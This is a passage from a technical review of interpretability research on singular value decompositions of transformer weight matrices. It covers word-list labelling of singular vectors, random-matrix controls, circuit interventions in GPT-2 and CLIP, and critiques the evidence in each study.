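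One matrix is the QK matrix, which depends only on the weights. The other contains the attention scores from running the head on text. For a passage of 256 tokens, it has 256 rows, one for each current token, and 256 columns, one for each token it might attend to. Lee subtracts each row's average, which leaves the attention unchanged because softmax, the function that turns scores into attention, depends only on differences within a row. The passages came from five books, including works by Dickens and Darwin.

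The table gives the median over all heads. For comparison, it includes the number of components that random matrix theory predicts for the product of independent random query and key matrices of the same size.

| Model | Head dimension | QK matrix | Random product (calculated) | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 52 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 55 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 108 | 11 |
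| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 105 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 109 | 10 |

Lee's description of the QK spectrum as flat in every model is fair for GPT-2, where reaching 90% of the total takes nearly as many components as it would for noise, but the spectra of the other four models are clearly more concentrated than noise. The largest component also holds 4% to 6% of the total in the median head, compared with 1% to 3% for a random product. This is compatible with the strong query outliers that Staats and colleagues found, because a few directions can rise well above the noise while holding a small share of the total. The number of components needed to reach 90% depends mostly on the rest.

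The attention scores are far more concentrated, with 41% to 72% of the total in a single component. Doubling the head dimension from 64 to 128 raises the effective rank of the QK matrix, but the scores still need only about ten components. Lee concludes that the concentration comes from the text, not the weights. This is mathematically plausible because a score depends on the QK matrix only through the inputs on either side of it, and inputs that occupy few directions use few of its pieces. But the comparison does not isolate the text as the cause. The scores in the four newer models include the rotation that encodes position, which the QK matrix leaves out. Lee's formulas also include pairs in which the attended token comes later, which these models mask. Running a random QK matrix on the same inputs would show how much of the concentration the text alone produces.

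Lee also argues that no fixed low-rank version of the weights can exploit this concentration, because the few directions in use change with every context. That does not follow from the ranks, since two passages could each need ten components and share the same ten, and a single fixed reduction would then serve both. Settling this would require comparing the directions across passages, but Lee compares only how many there are.

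When Lee kept only the ten largest components of a head's scores, 15% to 23% of the attention went to different tokens in the median case, even though those components hold 90% or more of the total. With 40 components, that share fell to 2.5% to 7%. Lee did not measure how these errors add up over many layers or how they affect the model's predictions.

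## Labelling studies: reading singular vectors as lists of words

A singular vector can differ clearly from the noise baseline without anyone knowing what it represents. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried to find out what GPT-2's singular vectors represent by translating them into words. They published the results on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, as *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*.

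### From a matrix to word lists

Millidge and Black took the SVD of one matrix at a time, a head's OV product or an MLP's input or output matrix, and kept the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. They used the unembedding to rank the tokens for each vector, as in the weather-word example, and read the top and bottom tokens. In GPT-2, the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding matrix.

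Each list describes only one of the two singular vectors paired with a singular value. For an MLP matrix, the other vector is a pattern over neurons and has no word list. For an OV matrix, both vectors lie in the residual stream, but Millidge and Black projected only one of them, so their lists do not pair what a head reads with what it writes.

Many of Millidge and Black's examples come from layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, close to the end of the network. Head 10 in that layer deals broadly with reading and media. Its second vector lists words about writing, the third and fourth words about recording, the fifth and sixth journals and newspapers, and the seventh social media, especially Twitter. Head 3 has no overall theme, but it has separate vectors for cold weather, rain, and dogs and other animals, and it has fire words and ice words at opposite ends of one direction. In other heads, some lists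 contain only punctuation patterns, and others have no theme that Millidge and Black could identify.

The first vector, which corresponds to the largest singular value, is usually one of the uninformative ones. It mostly tracks word frequency, almost always with the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary at one end and the least frequent at the other. Davis Brown, who co-wrote a study of singular vectors in image classifiers, reported something similar in VGG-16, where the top direction tended to respond to a fur or hair texture common to many classes. He also found the singular directions easier to interpret than individual neurons in some cases.

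### Counting the readable directions

Millidge and Black hand-labelled the first 40 directions of every MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium. Labelling all 960 directions took about six hours, or about 22 seconds each. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected lists with two clear themes and most borderline cases.

They then automated the task with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. They used one prompt to have GPT-3 identify what most of the words in a list had in common, and a second to have it check whether the proposed answer was correct. A direction counted as interpretable if it passed both steps.

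| | Hand labels | GPT-3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| Matrices | MLP input | MLP input and output |
| Directions per matrix | first 40 | first 30 |
| Early to late layers | almost steady rise | from about 40–50% to 80–90% interpretable |
| First to last direction | low, then high, then lower | flat at about 70–80% |

Lists from later layers were more readable by both hand and GPT-3 labelling. The two methods gave different results for how readability varies with the order of the singular values, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. In the hand labels, the first direction is unreadable, and readability then rises before declining in later directions, while in the GPT-3 labels it hardly changes across the first 30 directions.

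Part of this disagreement probably comes from the prompt. Its first worked example is a list of very common tokens, including "the", "and", "a" and a comma, with the sample answer "most of these words are prepositions". The first singular vector often produces a list like this. The human labellers rejected such lists as merely reflecting token frequency, but GPT-3 was given an example in which one was accepted. This would remove the dip at the first direction. The lack of a decline in later directions is harder to explain. The GPT-3 run stopped at 30 directions and covered other models and matrices. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the second prompt caught only some of them.

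Neither method had correct labels to check against. Millidge and Black tested their prompts on a few familiar lists and sometimes preferred GPT-3's judgement to their own. They did not report mixing in lists from random vectors, so the rate of false positives is unknown. If a labeller found a theme in 30% of meaningless lists, an observed rate of 45% in early layers would mean that only about 21% of the directions had a real theme, and 85% in late layers would mean about 79%. False positives at that rate would inflate the early-layer figure most, but the share of directions with a real theme would still rise with depth.

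A blind test would measure whether a description helps someone predict when a direction is active. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes one for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. A language model is given a sentence that strongly activates a neuron, with the activating token marked, and chooses among five descriptions, one of that neuron and four of other neurons. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The same test would work for the input directions of an MLP matrix, because multiplying the layer's input by a singular vector shows which sentences activate that direction. A description vague enough to fit any list would have no advantage in this test.

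### What the random-matrix control leaves open

Millidge and Black also applied their procedure to matrices of independent Gaussian numbers and found no themes in the lists. This rules out that the unembedding turns every vector into a coherent list. But a Gaussian matrix is a weak control for a trained one because it has no relation to the model's vocabulary. A trained matrix could reflect the structure of the vocabulary without having learned a distinct function for each singular vector.

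Suppose that E is the unembedding, with one row per token, and that each row of a matrix W is a random mixture of those token vectors. Then W = GE, where G is a 4,096 by 50,257 matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. The expected value of WᵀW is

4,096 s² EᵀE

The leading right singular vectors of W therefore tend to resemble those of E. If the main directions of E group related words, the lists for W will look meaningful too, even though G is noise. A real MLP input matrix isn't a random mixture like GE, but its gradient updates are built from the layer's inputs, which contain token vectors. GE would therefore be a fairer control than a Gaussian matrix.

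A commenter on the post brought up latent semantic analysis, an information-retrieval method much older than transformers. It counts how often each word occurs in each document, reweights the counts, and takes the SVD of the resulting table. The dimensions are often readable as topics, at least after a further rotation. Since this method uses no neural network, readable singular vectors alone are not evidence of sophisticated processing. The commenter was unsure what followed from this, since much of what people call semantic processing may itself consist of simple statistical associations. Millidge and Black similarly describe many early-layer themes as loose "association clusters", such as words typical of sports articles.

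Another useful control would be to mix the 64 output directions of an OV matrix at random into 64 new perpendicular directions, then label both sets blind. This would test whether the singular vectors are special among the directions a head can write. If the mixtures were just as readable, the theme would belong to the head's output space as a whole. This is plausible for a head like head 10, whose vectors all concern related subjects. Replying to a comment, the researchers accepted that the network might use directions that combine several singular vectors, which their method could not rule out. Instability and superposition are further reasons to doubt that the singular vectors are special.

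Millidge and Black's search tool shows how much of a singular vector its word list can miss. The tool converts a user's words into a vector in the residual stream and returns every singular vector whose cosine similarity with it is above 0.15 or below −0.15. This threshold is strict, at nearly five times the standard deviation expected for random directions. A search for fire words returned the fire direction Millidge and Black had already identified, along with directions for ice and rain with negative similarity. But when they converted a singular vector's own top tokens back into a vector, its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5. The top tokens, converted this way, therefore account for about a quarter (0.5²) of the original vector's squared length. Millidge and Black could not explain the loss and suspected that a better similarity measure would reduce it.

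### How well a list predicts an effect

In GPT-2 medium, deleting the fire direction made "fire" less likely after a prompt that called for it. This links one list to the model's output, but the direction is in layer 22, where a list should work best. Reading a list from an earlier layer means assuming that intermediate vectors share a space with the output vocabulary. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) names this assumption as the method's main limitation.

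Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how well the predicted scores match the real effect in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They added a direction to the stream at one layer and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. They compared the ranking of those changes with the ranking the unembedding predicts, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the approximate range of correlations in each group of layers, numbered from 0.

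| Layers | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six layers, the list for an MLP output direction predicted almost nothing about the effect of adding that direction. In the later layers before the last, the lists were a rough guide at best. The high value in the last layer is unsurprising. Manvi and Tajreen took the directions from separate decompositions of 512-column blocks, so these figures do not apply exactly to the singular vectors of the whole matrix. The effects are also averages over at most eight short texts.

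Manvi and Tajreen chose blocks because they judged whole-matrix singular vectors to be poor at capturing what a layer writes. They measured the average share of the squared length of the layer's output that lies along each direction, minus the share for a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, this was 0.015 for whole-matrix vectors and 0.122 for block vectors. The comparison is unfair to the whole-matrix vectors and gives no reason to reject them. The default settings give 36 directions of each kind. Whole-matrix vectors are perpendicular, so their shares cannot add up to more than 1, and together they capture about 54% of the output (36 × 0.015). The block vectors' shares add up to 4.4, which is possible only if many of them point in nearly the same direction.

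A direction may matter even if its word list is unreadable. *Weight Patching* (2026) extracts activation vectors from three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. These vectors carry the effect of an instruction in the prompt. They are not singular vectors, but they can be read the same way, by projecting them onto the vocabulary. This gave only limited insight into what they do, even though their function is clear.

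This may partly explain why the method fails on QK matrices. Millidge and Black never obtained useful lists from them and suspect that QK matrices mostly handle syntax and position. Some heads, for instance, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, whatever that token is, so their directions would not favour any particular group of words. QK vectors are directions that a head reads, but that alone can't explain the failure. MLP input vectors are also directions that a layer reads, and in GPT-2 medium they gave more readable lists than the MLP output vectors did.

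Singular vectors also become more readable in later layers of newer and larger models, though in a different kind of matrix. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) examines Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B. For a given input, it expresses the computation up to each layer as a matrix and decomposes that matrix. The singular vectors gave unintelligible lists in early layers and words such as "bridge", "Golden" and "highway" in later ones. Each matrix describes how a model handles one text, so this does not replicate the earlier finding on weights. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak (2026) is a closer follow-up. It decomposes MLP weight matrices into units that detect one pattern and write another, but it tests only models in the GPT-2 family.

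### The output layer of newer language models

The method needs no projection at the unembedding, because each left singular vector already has one entry per token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies the method to Gemma-2-2B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, and lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 left singular vectors.

In GPT-OSS-120B, the first list contains punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and". Other lists contain software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", words in capitals such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED", Chinese characters, or numbers. One list in Gemma contains adverbs such as "Ironically" and "inevitably", and another contains French plural adjectives. The most coherent lists in Qwen consist of Korean characters, which may have only their script in common.

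Gemma's first list is stranger, with words such as "myfelf" and "Monfieur", in which the long s of old printed books has become an f. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data includes a large volume of historical documents and that they dominate the structure of the output layer. But the list can only contain tokens from the vocabulary, and the presence of "myfelf" in the vocabulary already shows, without any SVD, that such text was used to build it. These words may top the first vector simply because they are rare. First vectors in GPT-2 separate frequent from rare tokens. Miyashita lists only one end of each vector, and because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, that could be the frequent end in GPT-OSS and the rare end in Gemma. Printing the lowest-scoring tokens would help to check this.

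Miyashita scores the coherence of a list by the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of its top tokens. The score is partly circular. If wₜ is the row for token t, its component along the i-th input direction is

wₜ·vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ(t)

where uᵢ(t) is the token's entry in the left singular vector. The procedure selects the tokens with the largest uᵢ(t), which are the tokens whose rows have the largest components along vᵢ. They share that component by construction, and where σᵢ is large this can make their rows similar whatever the words mean. This could explain why the leading vectors score highest in all three models. The average scores were 0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma, but Miyashita gives no score for randomly chosen tokens. A matrix whose rows all share a strong common direction would score well on those too.

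He proposes the method as a safety check before release. Several Qwen lists, from both the base model and the version further trained to follow instructions, contain words he judged ethically unsuitable to print. He withholds these lists, although researchers can request them, so readers can't judge from the paper how serious the problem is. Each list shows which words would score highly if the final stream vector pointed along a given direction. Whether it ever does depends on the rest of the network, so finding such words in a list doesn't show that the model tends to produce them, but it is a reason to test the model with prompts.

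A second application is finding "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that were rare in training and can make a model behave erratically. For each token, Miyashita adds up σₖ|uₖ(t)| over all k and flags scores more than two standard deviations below the average. In GPT-OSS this flagged 9,819 tokens, including a Chinese one already known to cause trouble. One confirmed case among so many candidates is weak evidence that the method is accurate, and Miyashita calls for tests on labelled glitch tokens. The SVD may also be unnecessary. By the formula above, the score is the sum of the absolute coordinates of the token's row in the basis of right singular vectors, so tokens with short rows will usually score low, and measuring row length directly would be simpler.

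### From nearest words to combinations of concepts

A list of the nearest tokens can describe only one aspect of a vector. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that represents a red apple. If the available labels include "red" and "apple" but no phrase for both, the nearest label will leave out half of the meaning. The paper studies CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. Its method, SITH, instead describes each vector as a weighted sum of several concepts.

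One study decomposes the OV matrices of the last four layers of CLIP's image network, which have 16 heads each, and projects the output directions into the space CLIP uses for both images and text. CLIP's text network converts phrases from ConceptNet, a large public database of concepts, into vectors in that space. A selection algorithm first picks the phrase closest to the singular vector. At each later step, it scores every phrase by its similarity to the part of the vector still unexplained, plus λ times its average similarity to the phrases already chosen. After each choice, it refits the weights of the chosen phrases by least squares, keeping them non-negative.

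With five phrases and λ = 0.3, the first vector of one head becomes a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two more red phrases. Another vector combines "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". A third combines "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which together suggest a pair more clearly than any one of them alone.

The researchers measured how closely each combination reconstructs its vector and had GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rate the coherence of the phrases from 1 to 5. Taking the nearest phrases gave coherent sets but poor reconstructions, and adding more phrases hardly improved them. With λ at zero, the algorithm reconstructed the vectors well, but from phrases that often had little in common. Positive values of λ gave a compromise between coherence and reconstruction. The coherence ratings are weak evidence about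 CLIP because the λ term favours phrases that are similar to one another, so it will tend to produce a theme whether or not the vector has one.

The other checks depend less on how the phrases look. Replacing all the singular vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions barely changed accuracy on several image classification tasks, even though no reconstruction was perfect. In a vision-language model's ratings, the images whose representations were closest to a vector also tended to match that vector's description.

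In the strongest test of the labels, Gentile and colleagues used them to choose which singular values to change. They worked with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can mislead a classifier about the type of bird. They used a language model to identify the concept sets that described backgrounds, then set the corresponding singular values to zero. The table gives accuracy overall and for the combination of bird and background on which the classifier did worst.

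| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Singular values chosen by SITH removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing random singular values slightly reduced accuracy, so the labels must have carried information about what the directions do. None of the GPT-2 results above include a comparable experiment with labels chosen in advance. Working with single vectors adds much less than having labels at all. TextSpan, an earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations on images, achieved most of the improvement, although SITH needs no images to find its labels.

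Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the vectors relevant to a classification task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures, while random rescaling lowered it slightly. Gentile and colleagues also removed vectors with labels related to nudity or violence, aiming to make unsafe queries retrieve safe matches. The share of unsafe text queries with the right safe image among the first ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%, and the share for unsafe image queries from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a related model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. SITH edits only attention heads, so any unsafe content that the MLP layers add to the stream would remain.

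## Interventions on single directions inside circuits

A word list shows what a direction looks like through the unembedding. To learn what the direction does, researchers remove it, replace it or rescale it, and then run the network. Millidge and Black made an early attempt on GPT-2 medium by subtracting one piece from a matrix:

W′ = W − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The other pieces stay the same, but an input along vᵢ now produces no output, and the matrix can no longer write along uᵢ. Removing the fire direction made "fire" less likely, and removing an ice direction made it more likely. This is roughly what one would expect from the word lists, since a direction that promotes ice words and opposes fire words would make "fire" less likely.

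Neither edit changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black suspected that many layers do similar processing, so deleting one piece leaves most of that processing intact.

Even a dramatic effect would not have shown that singular vectors are the right directions to edit. For any perpendicular unit vectors b₁, b₂, … that span the input space,

W = (Wb₁)b₁ᵀ + (Wb₂)b₂ᵀ + …

so a researcher can cut a matrix into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways and delete one of those instead. The SVD is special because its output directions are perpendicular as well. Whether the network's computation respects that property is an empirical question, and answering it takes a comparison with some other orthogonal basis. Most of the experiments below compare singular vectors only with one another.

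### Signals between attention heads

Edits have been more informative inside a circuit, a group of components that carry out a task together. The usual test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads pass this information to mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

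Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked whether the weights alone reveal these connections. They began with the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. For an inhibition head that affects where a mover head attends, it is

‖W_OVᵀW_QK‖ / (‖W_OV‖ ‖W_QK‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high score means that the first head writes in directions the second one reads. Applied to whole heads, the score was mostly noise. Pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

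Decomposing the earlier head helped a great deal because the score for a whole OV matrix can hide a single high-scoring piece. For one piece σuvᵀ, the score reduces to ‖W_QKᵀu‖ / ‖W_QK‖. The singular value cancels, so a weak piece can score as high as a strong one. The squared score of the whole matrix is the average of its pieces' squared scores, weighted by σᵢ². Suppose all 64 pieces are equally strong, one scores 0.2, and the rest score 0.036, which is typical of a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The whole head then scores only 0.044, close to the score of a random direction.

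In inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero), one piece scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant piece. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads through two pieces. The method failed on a third type of connection, in which one head affects a later head's keys, because no piece stood out.

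Merullo and colleagues then set singular values to zero one at a time. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the piece with the highest composition score generally cut the inhibition score by 7–14%, although doing so in head 7.3 had little effect. They also tried keeping only one of the 64 pieces in each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to about 0.3 when they kept the piece with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value. So within these heads, the size of a piece's singular value is a poor guide to its importance for the task.

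The signal encodes position. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one of its output directions. Multiples of one sign made the mover head attend less to the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the opposite sign made it attend less to the second, regardless of which name was correct. Intervening on random heads or unrelated pieces did not have this effect.

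An edit along one direction can mislead because it may change the output through a route the model does not normally use. To check for this, the researchers swapped the activity along the inhibition directions between minimally different prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the gap in score between the right and wrong names and reversed the model's choice in 35% of cases. A vector that other researchers had optimised for this task by gradient descent reached 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions read off the weights therefore did nearly as well as the one fitted to the task, although neither reversed most choices.

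A second task tested the same mechanism on longer lists. The prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a new order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the strength of three inhibition pieces together and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. Each list position had its own region in the three-dimensional space of strengths. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may be part of why the model does badly on long lists. Setting the three strengths to suitable values raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight. The gain shows that these directions can control the choice, but the researchers used the position of the correct answer to set the values, so the method cannot improve accuracy on prompts whose answer is unknown.

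A high composition score does not show what a connection does. The strongest newly found link to head 9.9 came from a piece of head 8.3, yet removing that piece changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that would plausibly continue the text, such as "pork" after "eating" but not after "drinking". Steering with its output direction shifted the mover head's attention only slightly and inconsistently.

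*Talking Heads* used other heads and other singular vectors as controls, but did not test a rotated basis for the same head. The five-standard-deviation result is still indirect evidence for the singular vectors over a random basis. If head 9.9 reads a single direction within the output space of head 8.6, a random basis of that space would spread the direction over all 64 vectors, and the highest score would typically be about three standard deviations above the mean. Chance alignment would usually give a score below five, although this calculation covers one pair of heads in one small model. The researchers found a similar dominant piece in an inhibition head of Pythia-160m. They could not compute these QK scores for models that encode position by rotation, as most recent models do.

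### Which pieces produce an attention score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, decomposed the reading side instead. They folded the biases into each QK matrix of GPT-2 small and split every attention score into 64 contributions, one for each pair of singular vectors. They then added contributions from largest to smallest, stopped once the sum reached or exceeded the full score, and treated the rest as noise. If the contributions were 9, 6, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3, the full score would be 15, so they would keep only the 9 and the 6, since the other six sum to zero.

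When a head placed more than half its attention on one token, the rule usually kept 20 or fewer contributions, and often two or three. Franco and Crovella take this as evidence that attention scores are sparse in the singular basis. But the rule also returns small sets for random input, which weakens this evidence. If the 64 contributions were independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, the rule would keep about four for a total one standard deviation above zero, and about nine for a total two standard deviations above. A head computes its score as a dot product of a 64-number query and a 64-number key, and rotating both in the same way leaves the score unchanged. Counting contributions in randomly rotated coordinates would therefore be an easy and better baseline, and would show how much of the sparsity is specific to the singular vectors. The paper does not include this test.

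Which pieces a head used is more persuasive evidence than how many it used. Across 256 prompts, inhibition head 8.6 used much the same six pieces each time it attended strongly. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on one. Head 3.0, which has to compare whole tokens to detect duplicates, used many. When the heads were not attending strongly, they used very different pieces. Lee claims that the few directions in use change with every context. Here they recurred, but the prompts came from only 15 templates.

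The pieces can also be meaningful when their word lists are unreadable. Franco and Crovella took the twelve pieces that mover head 9.9 used most often and measured how much of each token's vector lay in the space spanned by their key-side directions. This measure cleanly separated names from other words. Millidge and Black had found nothing readable in QK matrices using the unembedding, but the problem may have been that projection rather than the directions.

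The method uses the selected pieces to trace a circuit backwards. For each piece, it measures how much every earlier head wrote along the direction being read, then keeps the heads that supply 70% of the total. A trace from three mover heads, limited to its most frequent connections, contained 21 heads. Of the 16 heads in the known circuit that could have appeared, 11 did. Tracing with the full vectors instead of the selected pieces missed most of the known heads.

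Franco and Crovella tested the connections by deleting or doubling the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the selected directions. Deleting it usually made the model worse at the task, and doubling it usually made the model better. The edits typically changed the affected vector's length by less than 1%, and its cosine similarity with the original generally stayed above 0.999. However, some edits to the input of head 9.6 reduced its attention to the intended token but improved the model's answers, presumably because other components compensated.

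The control edits changed the same number of singular vectors, chosen at random from those the rule had rejected. This is a weak control because the rejected contributions sum to zero or less by construction, so directions drawn from them should matter less to the attention score. Random directions from the head's whole 64-dimensional input space would have been a harder test, and a rotated basis would have been harder still.

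The later papers define a signal more strictly. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the attention would not have occurred if those components had not written there. They measure attention by how strongly a head prefers one token to the average of the others. The method finds a circuit for an individual prompt in one run of the model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2026) apply an improved version to indirect object identification in four languages. The languages share many components, but the signals between those components are often specific to one language, which a map of heads alone would not show.

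### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues extended the approach to every attention and MLP matrix of GPT-2 small, and let an optimiser choose the directions. With biases folded in, each QK matrix has 64 nonzero singular values, each OV matrix 65, and each MLP matrix 768 or 769. That makes about 37,000 directions in the model. Every direction gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, its mask, which multiplies its singular value. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

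KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σ mᵢ

Here p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and p_M is the masked model's. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. The second term penalises every direction that remains in use, and λ (0.00015 in these experiments) sets the strength of the penalty.

Lowering a mask does not simply delete a direction. In the OV and MLP matrices, piece i receives the input

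mᵢx + (1 − mᵢ)x_corrupt

where x_corrupt comes from running a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. A direction with a mask of zero therefore continues to work, but on the wrong prompt. This keeps later layers within the range of inputs they expect. The QK matrices have no such replacement, so a masked QK direction really does drop out of the attention score.

The study covers three tasks, the first of which is indirect object identification. In "greater than", the model completes a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the pronoun task, it continues "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". A direction counts as kept if its final mask value is above 0.01. The numbers of directions in the table are calculated from the percentages and ranks above.

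| Task | Directions kept | Approximate number | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 3,200 | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 4.8% | 1,800 | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 1,200 | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues call the loss in performance minimal, which is fair for pronouns but less so for indirect objects, where accuracy fell by nine percentage points. Exact match is a harsh measure for "greater than", since many years are valid answers, but 0.33 is still low. "Few" is also relative, because a circuit of 3,200 directions is far too large for a person to read. Masked OV and MLP directions still receive a closely related prompt, so the table shows how many directions are enough to carry what distinguishes two similar prompts, not that the model could do without the other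 90% or more.

The weights supply only the basis, and the masks that select directions from it come from one to two thousand training prompts per task. A direction can therefore have relevant top tokens and still get a low mask. One direction in layer 11 has the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "her" and a singular value of 22.07, more than twice that of any other gendered direction the researchers list, but its mask was almost zero. It was about equally active in prompts about men and about women (0.755 and 0.774), so it could not help the model choose a pronoun. A direction in layer 10 with a similar word list had an average activation of −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, and its mask was 1.

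A low mask doesn't prove that a direction does nothing, though. In a head the model uses for "greater than", one QK direction gave its highest score to the crucial year in 91% of prompts, yet its mask was 0.00003. Other directions in the head did the same job, and the penalty favours dropping duplicates.

Ahmad and colleagues describe separate functions for several directions in mover head 9.6. The first QK direction responds to the first token of the text. The seventh gives names positive scores, averaging 3.52, and verbs negative scores, averaging −4.44. The twenty-eighth responds strongly to names, especially at first mention. These descriptions rest on observed scores, as Ahmad and colleagues did not edit each direction to measure its contribution to the answer.

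The learned selection reportedly matched the original model much better than the directions with the largest singular values or a random choice of directions, though the paper gives no figures for either. Both alternatives select from the same singular vectors, so they don't test whether singular vectors work better than another basis. That would require training masks in a rotated basis with the same loss, which the paper does not do. If the rotated basis needed many more directions to reach the same divergence, that would be evidence for using singular vectors. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal justification for treating singular directions as units of computation, and that fixed directions may restrict what the masks can find.

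### Steering a pronoun

The pronoun task includes a direct intervention. For each gendered OV direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured its average activation in prompts about men and in prompts about women. They then replaced the activation aᵢ in a given prompt with the average aᵢ′ for the other gender, by adding

s · (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)σᵢvᵢ

to the final stream vector, where vᵢ is the direction the piece writes in their notation. At s = 1 the edit moves the activation to a value the model might actually produce. Larger values of s amplify the change. The table gives the average score of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one, and the share of correct predictions that flipped.

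| Amplification s | "He" prompts: score difference | Flipped to "she" | "She" prompts: score difference | Flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

In the unamplified row, swapping the activations was nearly enough to turn "he" into "she" but rarely turned "she" into "he", so these directions account for only part of how the model arrives at "she". The complete reversals that the paper emphasises need amplification, and an edit twenty times the size of the natural change is weak evidence about how the model normally operates.

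The test is also partly circular. The edit goes straight into the final stream vector, after all the layers, so only the last normalisation and the unembedding act on it. The researchers had picked directions whose word lists contain pronouns, meaning the unembedding turns them into pronoun scores, so a large enough push along them was bound to change the pronoun. The experiment does add a measurement of how large the effect is at natural strength. The four versions of the test differ only in their prompts and in which gendered directions they swap, so none compares the effect with that of random directions of the same strength.

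### Units and blocks in MLP layers

*Talking Heads* and the first sparse-decomposition paper concentrate on attention, while *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* covers MLP layers. It pairs each detecting direction with a writing direction, and Xue and Andrzejak call each pair a detector-effector unit. Their score, Subspace Contribution Analysis, estimates each unit's direct contribution to a prediction. Across the GPT-2 family, it identifies dominant pathways with a small fraction of the compute needed by methods that train an auxiliary model, such as sparse autoencoders.

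Xue and Andrzejak also stress that their units stay faithful to the original weights, which an auxiliary model may not. This is an advantage over learned features, but it isn't specific to the SVD, because the rank-one pieces from any orthonormal basis add up to exactly the same matrix. A direct contribution, as usually defined, leaves out what later layers do with a unit's output, so in early layers it may be a poor estimate of the unit's total effect.

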